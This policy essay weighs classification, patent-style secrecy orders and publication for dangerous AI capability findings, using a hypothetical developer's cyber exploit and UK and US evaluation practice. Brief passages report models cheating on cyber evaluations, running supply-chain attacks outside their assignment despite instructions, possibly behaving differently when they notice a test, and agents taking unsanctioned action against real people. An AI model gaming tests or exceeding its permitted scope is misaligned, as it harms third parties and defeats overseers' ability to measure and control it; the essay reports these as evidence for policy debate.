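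Approval would start early, since a developer would have to make a safety case before building its model. But Mark and Scher argue that research is dangerous as well as development, and approval would not stop researchers from publishing the discoveries that make dangerous models possible. They compare computer chips to fissile material and algorithmic advances to nuclear science. Governments usually regulate a technology after a disaster, as the United States did with aviation after a mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Mark and Scher fear that with a sufficiently powerful AI system, there may be no chance to learn from the first disaster. Under their scheme, Congress would let certain agencies classify sensitive research, including research done outside government, to keep it from malicious actors and rival states. They expect the scheme to face a serious First Amendment challenge.

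They observe that there are no widely publicised reports of anyone but a state having a nuclear weapon, and take this as evidence that such secrecy can work. They concede that secrecy may have contributed to this record indirectly.

The argument for secrecy is in some ways stronger for findings than for research, because a working exploit for an unrepaired flaw has far fewer harmless uses than a training method. A statute making findings secret from birth could also deal with the mismatch between A's 19 and the NSA's 21, since both results would be secret. It would apply equally to A, its auditors and an independent researcher who had downloaded a model, so nobody could avoid the rule by staying away from government contracts. It would also take effect immediately, whereas a finding that an official has to read before classifying may already have been posted.

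### Writing the definition

The proposal is easier to judge with a definition to look at. This one is hypothetical and follows the pattern of the Atomic Energy Act:

*"Restricted AI data" means all data concerning (1) the ability of an AI model to carry out, or materially assist, an attack that could cause mass casualties or disable critical infrastructure; (2) methods of bringing out that ability; and (3) outputs of a model that would provide such assistance, except data that the government has declassified or removed from the category.*

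The table applies it to the six parts of A's finding, on the assumption that some of the companies using the flawed software run critical infrastructure.

| Part | Does the definition catch it? | Similar material already public | Who needs it for defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare fact | Yes | Anthropic's description of what Mythos can do | Anyone deciding how urgently to strengthen a network |
| Score | Yes | The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 | Regulators, and companies choosing a model |
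| Threshold | Probably | Developers' published safety policies | Regulators and auditors |
| Elicitation method | Yes | Prompting a model to reason in steps | Outside testers checking A's result |
| Dangerous output | Yes | Exploits for flaws that have long had repairs | The maker of the software |
| Test questions | Probably | Practice exercises for security students | Other testing bodies |

The definition covers all six, including the threshold, which has the best case for openness. It also covers negative findings. If A's model had failed all 50 attempts, that result would still be data concerning the model's ability, and A could not use it to reassure a customer.

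Much of this material is already on the internet, unlike most nuclear weapons research when Congress created the restricted data category in 1946. Physicists had published the basic discoveries about fission before the war, but the government had paid for most of the weapons work and done it in secret, so Congress was largely extending existing controls. An AI category would have to begin by declaring public documents secret or by exempting them. If it copied the nuclear rule against commenting on open literature, cleared experts could not say whether an alarming claim was true, which would have been awkward after the encryption warning of December 2026.

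It is harder to accommodate people who need the information for defence. A has to tell the software's maker about the flaw, and the maker's engineers may well have no clearances. If the new law copied the nuclear offence for contractors, A's staff could be fined for making that report. Secrecy can also keep people from learning about a hazard. Quist describes a wartime case at the Y-12 uranium plant in Tennessee, where workers reportedly learned of the danger of an accidental chain reaction in their solutions only because a scientist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory happened to visit. Quist doubts that they were in real danger, since the plant's designers had allowed for the possibility and later measurements showed that the original equipment would have been safe. But workers should not have to rely on a chance visit to learn about a hazard.

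A narrower definition works better. Congress could limit the category to outputs that are not already public and would directly enable a serious attack, and any method developed specifically to obtain them. It could exempt disclosures to people who need the data for a repair. A's exploit would then be secret until users had installed the repair, but A's score, its threshold and the fact that the model crossed it could be published.

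The narrower definition is still hard to apply to the elicitation method. A security company might build the same tools as A, and train a model in the same way, to find holes in its customers' networks. The company would have to decide for itself whether its method was "developed specifically" to obtain dangerous outputs, before any official had looked at its work, and a mistake could be a crime. An ordinary classified document is at least marked. Requiring proof of intent would protect most honest researchers from prison, but they still would not know what they could publish.

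### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Congress also had trouble drawing boundaries in 1946. Quist recounts that the first draft of the Act tried to leave basic science free and restrict only the related technical information, but the drafters found the two too difficult to separate. Congress, worried by news of Soviet espionage, restricted nearly all atomic energy information. Officials have been declassifying parts of it ever since.

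The nuclear category is built around a more clearly defined object than an AI category could be. The U.S. Code defines an atomic weapon as a device whose principal purpose is to be a weapon or to help develop one. A general AI model has no such principal purpose. The ability to find flaws in software is useful to attackers, students and the engineers who repair those flaws.

This uncertainty about boundaries helps explain the alarm when Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, said that Biden administration officials had spoken to him of classifying the mathematics behind AI, as the government had once done with areas of physics. Sam Altman has disputed his account of the meetings. Whatever the officials said, current nuclear rules would be a weak precedent, because the Energy Department presumes that mathematics is unclassified, along with physics, chemistry, biology and other basic science.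 That presumption can be overridden, and Congress was willing to go further in the 1946 Act, but a law that made the mathematics of AI secret would be broader than today's nuclear system.

Nuclear weapons and AI also differ in what a person needs besides information. Phillips had a design but no plutonium, and he said he wanted to show that the government needed stronger safeguards on the material. A spy who steals a warhead design faces the same obstacle. Nuclear secrecy can therefore survive a fair number of leaks, because the controls on material remain after a design leaks. A software exploit needs only a computer and a connection to the target. Mark and Scher's comparison of chips to fissile material works reasonably well for training a new frontier model, which takes enormous numbers of chips, but does not help much with a finished exploit or a model that people have already downloaded.

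This difference can support either side. If there is no second barrier, the information matters more, and the government has a better reason to protect it. But secrecy then has to succeed almost every time, since one leak can give an attacker the whole capability. A small category therefore makes more sense than a large one, because officials could guard it closely and the people with access would know exactly what they were protecting.

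A large category would also burden civilian users. Nuclear power has far fewer suppliers than AI has users, yet officials eventually gave up much of the secrecy around it. The Energy Department presumes that information about civilian reactors is unclassified, apart from uranium enrichment, and the Atomic Energy Act calls for a free exchange of ideas and criticism where security allows. An AI law would need a similar list of presumptions from its first day. It would also need a quick way to declassify findings, since five years between reviews would be too long for an exploit that a repair could make harmless in a month.

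With these exceptions, the category would contain little beyond specific outputs like A's exploit and perhaps some unusually effective elicitation methods. The government could protect most of those by ordering the company that holds them not to disclose them, and other researchers would not have to guess whether their own work was born secret.

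## The case for secrecy orders modelled on patent law

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US government can already order individual patent applicants to keep their inventions secret. A patent normally gives an inventor the exclusive right to an invention for a limited time in exchange for describing it publicly, but a secrecy order halts this exchange.

The Invention Secrecy Act applies to private inventions as well as the government's own, so it covers information that ordinary classification cannot. But it depends on the inventor filing a patent application, which someone with an AI finding has little reason to do. Secrecy orders for AI findings would therefore need a new statute, and the Act's history offers some guide to what to copy.

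### How an invention becomes secret

The patent office screens every new application for subject matter that might affect national security, according to Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*. U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* then sets different tests depending on whether the government has a property interest in the invention. If it does, the agency concerned need only believe that publication *might* be detrimental to national security. If it does not, the Commissioner of Patents shows the application to the defence agencies, and the head of one of them must conclude that publication *would* be detrimental. The Commissioner must then issue a secrecy order, regardless of his own view.

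Even the stricter of these tests is easier to meet than the one for ordinary classification, because "detrimental" is a lower standard than "damage", as the Federation of American Scientists points out.

A secrecy order blocks both the patent and publication of the application. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, anyone who knows of the order and wilfully discloses the invention, or material information about it, without permission can be imprisoned for two years and fined $10,000. The Commissioner can also declare the invention abandoned, which forfeits the application and any claim to compensation. To stop inventors from avoiding an order by filing abroad, the Act requires a licence to seek a foreign patent on anything invented in the United States until six months after the American filing. If an order is in force, the agency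 behind it must agree to the licence.

The US patent office's notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes three types of secrecy order, which vary in severity. One mainly prevents unlawful exports while otherwise allowing the widest use of the invention. Another requires classified technical data in an application to be handled like any other classified material. A general order covers the remaining cases.

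Each order lasts at most a year and can be renewed only if the agency decides that the national interest still requires it. But an order in force during a war or a declared national emergency continues until some months after the war or emergency ends. President Truman's 1950 emergency declaration suspended the one-year limit until 1979.

The Act also entitles the inventor to compensation for the damage an order causes and for any government use of the invention. This right begins once the patent office says it would have allowed the application but for the order. If the inventor and the agency cannot agree on a sum, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest.

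An inventor who wants a secrecy order lifted can petition the patent office, which forwards the petition to a defence agency for decision. If the agency refuses, the inventor can then only appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Hansen (2026), a practising patent attorney, says in the video *Your patent sucks* that an inventor cannot ask a court to lift an order. The patent office expects to receive only about five petitions a year to rescind an order (USPTO, *Secrecy and License to Export*, 2026).

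### The orders in force

The newest official count puts 6,471 orders in force at the end of September 2024. It comes from Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces the patent office's figures:

| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New | Rescinded | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
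| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

Hansen gives a later total of 6,543, with 18 new orders on private inventors in fiscal 2025.

Over the five years in the table, private inventors received 76 of the 674 new orders, or about 11%. Their share ranged from nearly half in 2021 to none in 2024. The figures identify private inventors only among new orders, so nobody outside the government can calculate their share of all orders in force. The Federation of American Scientists (2016) reported that most orders apply to inventions developed with government support. The NSA, which would probably have the most interest in cyber findings, sponsored only two new orders in the period.

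The table also shows that the yearly review ends few secrecy orders. Agencies lifted 40 orders in 2024, fewer than one in 150 of those in force at the start of the year, and they lifted none in 2021. Release may also come too late to help the inventor. Agencies lifted 77 orders in 2018, and when the Federation of American Scientists asked whether any of those inventions had since been patented, the patent office had no record of one.

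### The argument for the model

No one seems to have published a full proposal for secrecy orders on capability findings. A report from the Future of Humanity Institute, formerly a research centre at Oxford, ranked ten tools the American government might apply to AI for national security purposes, from most to least likely. Secrecy orders came sixth and the "born secret" doctrine last. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, mentions the Act in discussing limits on AI research, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists it among precedents to study for controlling the techniques behind powerful models. Neither describes what an order on a test result would look like. The case for the model is therefore reconstructed from the Act itself.

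The main strength of a secrecy order is that the company it binds knows about it. The company receives a document that identifies what it must not disclose, and its staff commit a crime only if they know of the order and deliberately break it. A researcher at another company who works out the same method, and has never heard of the order, remains free to publish. If the law instead classified such findings automatically from the moment they were made, that researcher would have to guess whether the method was secret.

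A secrecy order could stop A from publishing its own score of 19 without imposing secrecy on the whole field. Ordinary classification leaves A free to publish that score. Officials could also fit the order to the danger, for example by letting A discuss the score with American customers but not foreign ones.

Another argument is that the government may use a broader power when it lacks a suitable one. The directive that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June was an export control, according to the Center for American Progress. If officials were mainly worried about a particular exploit or method, an order covering only that information would be much less disruptive than the loss of a product.

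In practice, the time limit and the right to compensation do little to restrain officials, even though an agency has to keep justifying an order and may have to pay for it. Renewal is close to automatic, and inventors struggle to prove a loss on something they were never allowed to sell. Sierra IP Law describes *Constant v. United States*, a 1980 case in which the Court of Claims let an inventor sue over lost financing and licensing. After a trial the inventor recovered nothing, because the evidence of damage was speculative. An appeals court later held that inventors must seek compensation under the Act and cannot instead claim that the government took their property unconstitutionally.

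The scope of a secrecy power can also grow. Around 1971, agencies wanted reviewers to consider restricting solar cells more than 20% efficient, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The federation's *Patent Office Weighs Patent Secrecy for "Economic Security"* reports that decades later, at Congress's direction, the patent office considered extending secrecy to protect inventions from foreign competitors. The temptation to extend secrecy for economic reasons would be stronger with AI, where the method that makes a model dangerous may also be very valuable commercially.

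### Developer A with and without a patent application

Most of A's finding cannot be patented, because the score, the threshold and the fact that the model crossed it are not inventions. The elicitation method is the best candidate for a patent, because a new way of training a model or connecting it to tools might qualify as a process.

A has good reasons not to apply for a patent. The patent office normally publishes an application after 18 months, which would reveal the method to A's rivals. Courts have also invalidated many software patents as too abstract, which is why Mondaq's *With Patent Enforcement Persistently Uncertain, High-Tech Startups Should Rediscover Trade Secrets* advises young technology companies to rely on trade secrets instead. Federal law protects a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because others do not know it (definition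 quoted in Villasenor, 2025, *John Villasenor Judiciary Subcommittee Testimony*). A's method probably meets both conditions.

If A files nothing, the patent office has nothing to screen and the Act does not apply. A may publish the whole finding, including the exploit, or keep all of it secret.

Suppose A's lawyers do apply for a patent on the method developed in the three weeks of tool-building and training. They cite the 19 successes in 50 to show that it works. The Commissioner refers the application to the NSA, which concludes that publication would be detrimental, and A receives a secrecy order.

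The order now makes the method secret, and probably the score too, since the score is material information about how well the method works. It does not cover A's threshold, which describes A's safety policy and not the invention. The order may well cover the exploit if A's lawyers included it in the application as an example. If they left it out, A could probably still publish it, even though it is the most dangerous part of the finding. The scope of the order therefore depends on how the lawyers drafted the application, and very little on which parts of the finding could hurt someone.

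The order would also hinder useful disclosures. If it covers the exploit, A would need a permit before telling the software's maker about the flaw, and a defence agency would decide whether to grant one. Orders have typically barred disclosure even to an inventor's own employees if they did not already know of the invention, so A could not freely brief a newly hired safety engineer. A could keep selling access to the model, as long as doing so did not reveal the method.

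Compensation would be doubtful. If the examiner rejects the application as abstract, A's right to compensation never begins. Even if it does begin, A would have to show what it lost by keeping secret a method that most companies in its position would have kept secret anyway.

### The cryptography orders of 1978

The best-known test of secrecy orders on civilian research came in cryptography, a field close to AI. In spring 1978, the patent office issued orders to two sets of inventors at the NSA's request. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had applied to patent a cipher device. Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle hoped to sell an inexpensive voice scrambler they had designed for telephones and citizens' band radios.

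Both sets of inventors objected publicly. Davida's university took up his case, newspapers reported the orders, and the government withdrew Davida's order in June and the Nicolai group's in October. Publicity and political pressure seem to have caused the withdrawals, since the yearly review was not yet operating and no court ruled on either order. The free speech question therefore stayed open. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) later wrote that orders on private inventors looked vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge but that nobody seemed to have brought one yet.

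The NSA still wanted to see cryptography research before it was published. A study group convened by the American Council on Education, an association of universities, considered compulsory review but in 1981 recommended a voluntary system. Authors would send their papers to the agency, which could ask for changes, but authors who disagreed could publish anyway. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he opposed even voluntary restraints.

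The two orders did different kinds of harm. An academic's career depends on publishing and on discussing work with students and colleagues. An order forbids both, and the loss is hard to value in money. Nicolai's group stood to lose customers, which the Act is meant to compensate, but a new business may fail before it is paid. Neither set of inventors had worked in a secret programme or agreed to secrecy in advance, which probably made the orders harder to defend than an order on a weapons contractor.

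The episode did not end the practice. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that cryptography patents have received hundreds of secrecy orders over the decades. The episode does suggest that orders are hardest to sustain against people who want to publish and have an institution's backing. In AI, that describes university researchers and independent evaluators better than it does A, which would like to keep its method private. A voluntary review like the one of 1981 might suit evaluators fairly well, since they often have continuing relationships with the developers and agencies whose models and data they need. It would not stop a researcher determined to publish an exploit.

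### What a new statute would need

Officials learn of inventions through patent applications, so a statute for AI findings would first need another way to inform them. Congress could require developers to report certain findings. A possible starting point is the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a June bill in the U.S. House of Representatives that would make some developers report to the Secretary of Commerce. The duty should be narrow. If developers had to report every test score, officials would receive more reports than they could review, so the statute might cover only working attacks that are not already public and methods developed specifically to produce such attacks. It should also protect developers that report promptly, or companies will have a reason to test less.

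Mondaq's *The Patent You Can Never Publish* explains that Britain screens patent applications by comparing performance figures, such as accuracy or power output, with limits the government sets in advance. A rule for AI could similarly require review of a report only if a result passes a set level. A British secrecy direction also stays in force if the inventor withdraws the application. An AI order should likewise attach to the information, so that A could not escape it by withdrawing its report.

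The NSA, which already assesses models, could recommend secrecy orders, and the Secretary of Commerce could decide whether to issue them. An agency that might want to use an exploit should not be the only one to decide whether the exploit's victims hear about it. The Secretary would have the power to refuse an order, which the Commissioner of Patents lacks. The order should list what A must withhold and whom A may tell despite the order, beginning with the software's maker.

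A year is too long for most of these orders. An order on A's exploit could end when users have installed the repair, and an order on the method could lapse after 90 days unless officials show that nothing comparable has become public. The burden of proof would have to be substantial, because agencies seldom lift patent secrecy orders. Congress should also leave out the exception for national emergencies, because a long emergency would turn a 90-day order into an indefinite one.

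Compensating a company like A would cost little, since its method was going to stay secret anyway. It would be harder to compensate an auditor that loses a client because it cannot publish its report, or a doctoral student who loses a thesis chapter. Neither can easily prove the kind of damages the Court of Claims required in *Constant*. A fixed payment for each month under an order would be crude, but it would compensate them without a trial and make agencies pay for every renewal.

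Anyone under a secrecy order should be able to ask a judge to lift it, which the present Act does not allow. A judge with access to the secret evidence could hear the appeal in private within a few weeks, and the government should have to prove that the order is necessary. Reports to Congress on how many orders were in force, and how many applied to academics, would let outsiders notice if use of the power was growing.

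One gap would remain, because only developers would have a duty to report. Suppose a university group downloads an open model, applies its own elicitation method and gets a working exploit. The group would not have to report it, and officials would learn of the exploit when everyone else did. Congress could extend the duty to anyone who tests a model, but then every student who tests a downloaded model would have to work out whether a result was reportable before discussing it, and would face penalties for guessing wrong. That comes close to the uncertainty of born-secret information, which an order addressed to a known party was supposed to avoid.

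## The case for publishing findings, in whole or in part

Some critics of the current American system want to reverse its default, so that the government publishes what its testers find unless an official can give a good reason not to. Others want it to publish the verdict of each test but withhold details an attacker could use. The two positions have much in common, because hardly anyone in the first group wants to publish a working exploit. They differ mainly over whether to publish scores and elicitation methods.

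### Who is asking for publication

Members of both parties objected after the White House told CAISI to pause its reports. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the National Cyber Director and the President's science adviser. Budd (2026) argues that open findings help later researchers and the organisations that design tests, and asks the officials to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He also praises the NSA's expertise and accepts that adversaries may try to steal American technology, so he is not objecting to classified testing itself.

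Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the Secretary of Commerce on 13 August to ask why officials blocked CAISI's reports (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). His main concern is that CAISI no longer publishes what it finds about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Under the administration's own AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to publish such evaluations "as appropriate". These findings are the easiest to publish because knowing that a chatbot repeats Chinese government talking points does not help anyone attack a network. For the same reason, they are a poor guide to what officials should do with cyber results.

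The Federation of American Scientists objected in October that Executive Order 14409 has the NSA Director help set the standard and then decide which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the access to catch a mistake. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, check the evaluation standards, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get early access to models. Neither proposal requires the government to publish a test result, so the federation's paper supports outside checking more than publishing findings.

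### How many evaluations CAISI has published

CAISI must have completed more evaluations than it has published. At least five evaluations are public. UK AISI lists three that it carried out jointly with CAISI or its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. They cover Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024, OpenAI's o1 a month later, and Kimi K3 in July 2026. Budd cites two more, from September 2025 and May 2026, on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI had by then been evaluating the company's models for more than a year, yet o1 is the only OpenAI model among the five.

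Both evaluations of American models date from 2024, before President Trump returned to office, and the other three concern Chinese models. So there was less openness about American models for the June pause to interrupt than the protests might suggest. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the agency access to new models but did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

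Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July that CAISI was still testing models. It also found that recent safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic credited UK AISI with discovering several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. UK AISI's much larger staff and budget may explain the difference, or CAISI may have reported its discoveries only in private. Outsiders cannot tell which, and a member of Congress deciding how much money to give CAISI has to rely on a private briefing.

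### What readers could do with the results

Test scores need scrutiny from outside researchers, who can find errors only in what they can read. UK AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In other work, it showed that giving a model more computing power during a test changes the measured capability. Public evidence also helps settle disputes about a developer's claims. When sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating what Mythos could do, Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, responded with *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, a report collecting all the public evidence its researchers could find. Outside researchers could not examine the NSA's assessment of the model in this way.

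The federation's research centres could also catch errors without publication, and they could see the full elicitation method, which the public would probably never get. But an agency chooses its own cleared reviewers, and it may not think to invite the person who would have spotted the mistake.

Defenders mostly need to know how urgent the danger is. On 1 December UK AISI announced that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network, and the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, issued advice at the same time. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the centre advised organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours and take offline any old systems they cannot monitor or repair. The centre's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, acknowledged that only the urgency was new.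 A company could follow all of this advice without seeing an exploit. The American encryption warning, issued a day later, called for similar urgency but gave readers much less information to judge whether it was justified.

If the government published which results bring a model under review, smaller developers would know what officials already tell the largest ones and would no longer have to guess. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export controls have dealt with this problem for decades. The government publishes a threshold, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a computer chip, and keeps its assessment methods classified. She suggests doing the same for AI, with a public, regularly updated list of the capabilities that lead to a review.

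Buyers need results they can compare. Budd argues that CAISI's published work on DeepSeek's security weaknesses lets businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. Buyers of American models have less information. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. That is too strong, given what UK AISI publishes, but it fairly describes most of the market.

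The American government once gave buyers more information. In the 2024 evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, testers ran three other models for comparison. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 90% of the cyber tasks meant for non-experts and 36% of those at apprentice level.

### Releasing the conclusion and withholding the detail

Officials who want to publish part of a finding need a way to decide which part. In December 2024, Pistillo and Stix proposed a "zoning taxonomy" that ties the degree of secrecy to how close a model is to serious harm.

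Under their scheme, developers first agree on red lines, levels of risk that would be unacceptable without adequate safeguards. They then work backwards to the simpler skills a model needs before it can reach a red line. Pistillo and Stix compare these to the skills a burglar needs to break into a vault, such as an understanding of locks and the hand-eye coordination to pick them. The developers arrange the skills in zones of increasing danger. When a test before release shows that a model has one of these skills, its developer tells a government AI institute. The institute protects the information more strictly for skills in more dangerous zones, and classifies it if necessary.

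For Developer A, the zones might range from explaining a known software flaw, to exploiting one, to taking over a whole network using a previously unknown flaw. A's finding that its model could explain a flaw would need little protection, while its finding of 19 successes in 50 attempts would get the most.

Pistillo and Stix deliberately do not address what the public should be told. If officials used the zones to decide that too, people would learn more about skills that are not yet dangerous than about those that are. Zoning also depends on models advancing through the zones slowly enough for someone to react. In UK AISI's December test, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while both newer models succeeded in every run they completed. A finer measure might have shown partial progress in between, but the change from failure to success took one generation of models.

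A simpler approach is to announce only that a model has passed a high threshold. Shevlane and colleagues sketched this for developers informing one another before release. Pistillo and Stix cite a 2024 proposal by Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo for more openness about models still in development, limited to confirming when one achieves a specific capability. Such an announcement tells an attacker very little, but it also hides how far the model passed the threshold. The announcement would be the same whether A's model had 10 successes or 50. Readers also have to know the threshold to understand the announcement, whether or not it creates a legal duty.

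An unclassified summary can include more. An author can take the secret passages out of a classified document and release the rest, or write a new text that avoids them. When the NSA repeated A's test, it got 21 successes where A had got 19. A summary of the NSA's result might read:

*The agency tested an unreleased model from Developer A. In 21 of 50 attempts, the model took control of a simulated company network. The threshold is 10. Testers gave the model software tools and spent several weeks training it further. They did not test it on real networks.*

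A reader of the summary learns roughly how hard the testers tried but not how to repeat their work, and still has to trust that the author left out nothing awkward. A cleared reviewer could compare the summary with the full report and say publicly whether it was fair, and the agency could set a date for releasing the rest. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* gives drug approvals and environmental permits as examples of decisions whose records courts, journalists and independent experts can eventually review. Executive Order 14409 does not require any summary.

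Developers already use versions of graded disclosure. Under Anthropic's 2024 safety policy, as Pistillo and Stix describe it, most staff would see a summary of a capability report without the most sensitive material, a smaller group would see a nearly complete version, and the public would get the key information when the company released the model. A finding can also become public in stages. In 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's product for operating a user's computer. OpenAI later described the episode publicly as an example of how outside testing had improved its security.

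The table applies the approaches to the six parts of A's finding. The zoning column extends Pistillo and Stix's idea to the public.

| Part | Publish by default | Zoning | Announce the threshold only | Unclassified summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare fact | Public | Public | Public | Public |
| Score | Public | Public in the early zones | Secret | Usually public |
| Threshold | Public | Public | Public | Public |
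| Elicitation method | Public in outline | Public in the early zones | Secret | Amount of effort only |
| Dangerous output | Secret until repaired | Secret until repaired | Secret | Secret |
| Test questions | A few samples | Secret | Secret | General description |

The bare fact of a finding and the threshold are public in every column, but the American framework classifies the thresholds and does not require anyone to announce a result.

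### What UK AISI publishes

British practice in 2026 comes closest to the last column. In April, UK AISI reported on Claude Mythos Preview, the version of Mythos that Anthropic had announced that month. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

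The testers said they could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. They also published how many attempts each model had and how much text it could process in each one, which lets outsiders judge whether the testers might have stopped too early. The testers expected that a larger allowance would have raised the scores.

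The evaluators left out exploit code, their prompts and the exercises. They also did not state a threshold, so readers learn how well the model did but not whether the British government considers that level of performance dangerous.

In the April report, Mythos could not finish a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. The testers warned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck on an ordinary computer network along the way. They were right to be cautious. In May, a newer version finished that simulation in 3 of 10 attempts and the first simulation in 6 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Because the results were published, people who had relied on the negative finding could read the correction. If the reports had been secret, the agency would have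 had to find everyone who had seen the first and send them the second.

UK AISI's September report on GPT-6 Astra covered what the model tends to do as well as what it can do. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reported that, in simulations, GPT-5.5 never completed an attack on software outside the limits of its assignment, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%. The testers had switched off the safeguards meant to block such activity, and they warned that the model might have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. These percentages are of little use to an attacker, but a company about to give Astra access to its own systems would want to know them.

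The December results were more alarming, which made them a harder test of the policy. UK AISI had built the simulated network, called Zero Energy, without deliberately planting a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it finished, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that the median cost of a successful run was $168 for the newer model and $429 for the older one. A criminal could learn from these figures that such an attack may be affordable, but defenders learn this too. A company that had assumed only governments could afford one would need to revise its plans.

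UK AISI also disclosed that it had made an error in setting up the network, which gave the models more access at the start than the testers intended and makes the result somewhat less impressive. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the testers still believe the models can probably do more than the published results show. Earlier in the year, UK AISI published a technical report on a worse failure, in which AI agents in one of its routine tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Readers could see both errors, but outsiders can rarely tell whether American officials have obeyed the ban on using classification to hide mistakes.

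Publication is easier for UK AISI than it would be for the NSA. UK AISI tests models on invented networks, so it has no list of weaknesses in real government systems to protect. The NSA could get the same advantage by running some of its tests on an invented network and publishing only those results. No one seems to have shown that UK AISI's reports helped an attacker, although such help would be hard to detect.

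### When harmless pieces add up

Opponents of partial release can reply that an enemy may learn a secret by combining facts that look harmless separately. American national security lawyers call this the mosaic theory, and the 2009 order's rule on compilations rests on the same idea.

Suppose Developer A announces that its model crossed the cyber threshold, and that its successes rose from 2 to 19 after A trained it on records of past intrusions. A week later, a software company issues an urgent patch and thanks A for its help. Together, these statements point an attacker to the software that had the flaw while many of the companies using it have not yet installed the patch, even though each statement seems safe alone. Anyone with a similar model also learns what kind of training to try.

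AI probably makes this objection stronger, because a model can collect and connect scattered facts much faster than a human analyst. UK AISI has tested a related possibility. In October it published a study of whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information, and what the results mean for attempts to control access to such tools.

The usual reply is that this reasoning has no stopping point, because any fact might be the last piece that somebody needs. If A's score is dangerous when combined with other facts, so are its threshold, the date of the test and its job advertisements for network specialists. So is the software company's repair notice, which has to be public so that people install the repair. An official could use the same argument to withhold everything CAISI has written, and a critic who had not seen the other pieces could not refute it.

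The reply is right about the general argument, but the danger in A's case is real, so officials should have to argue from particular cases. An official who classifies a compilation must already be able to describe the damage its disclosure could cause. The official should also have to list the pieces, explain what someone could do with them together, and say why withholding one of them would not be enough.

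In A's case, holding back two details would probably be enough. The software company could leave A's name out of its repair notice until most users had installed the repair, and A could say "further training" without mentioning the intrusion records. A could publish its score and threshold immediately. An official who could not name the other pieces of the mosaic would have to allow the finding to be published.

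## Whether secrecy would slow the spread of a dangerous capability

An agency that withholds a finding hopes that other people will reach the same capability later than they otherwise would, which gives defenders time to prepare. Suppose Developer B, a rival of A, ends up with a model that can also take over the simulated network. B could have got there by any of three routes:

- **Possibility:** B heard that A's model could do it and decided that the work was worth trying.
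- **Method:** B learned how A's testers brought the ability out and did the same with a model it already had.
- **Independent development:** B trained a better model for ordinary commercial reasons, and the ability came with it.

Keeping A's finding secret can make it harder for B to learn that the capability is possible or how to achieve it, but it has no effect on B's independent development. If B would have developed the capability on its own within weeks, secrecy delays its spread very little.

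### How quickly others catch up anyway

The best data concern open-weight models, the downloadable kind that a developer cannot control after release.

Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones. It scores models on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day up to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This test favors open-weight models, and the gap grows to six months if the open-weight model must have the higher estimated score. The true gap may be larger still, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and companies do not always release their most capable models.

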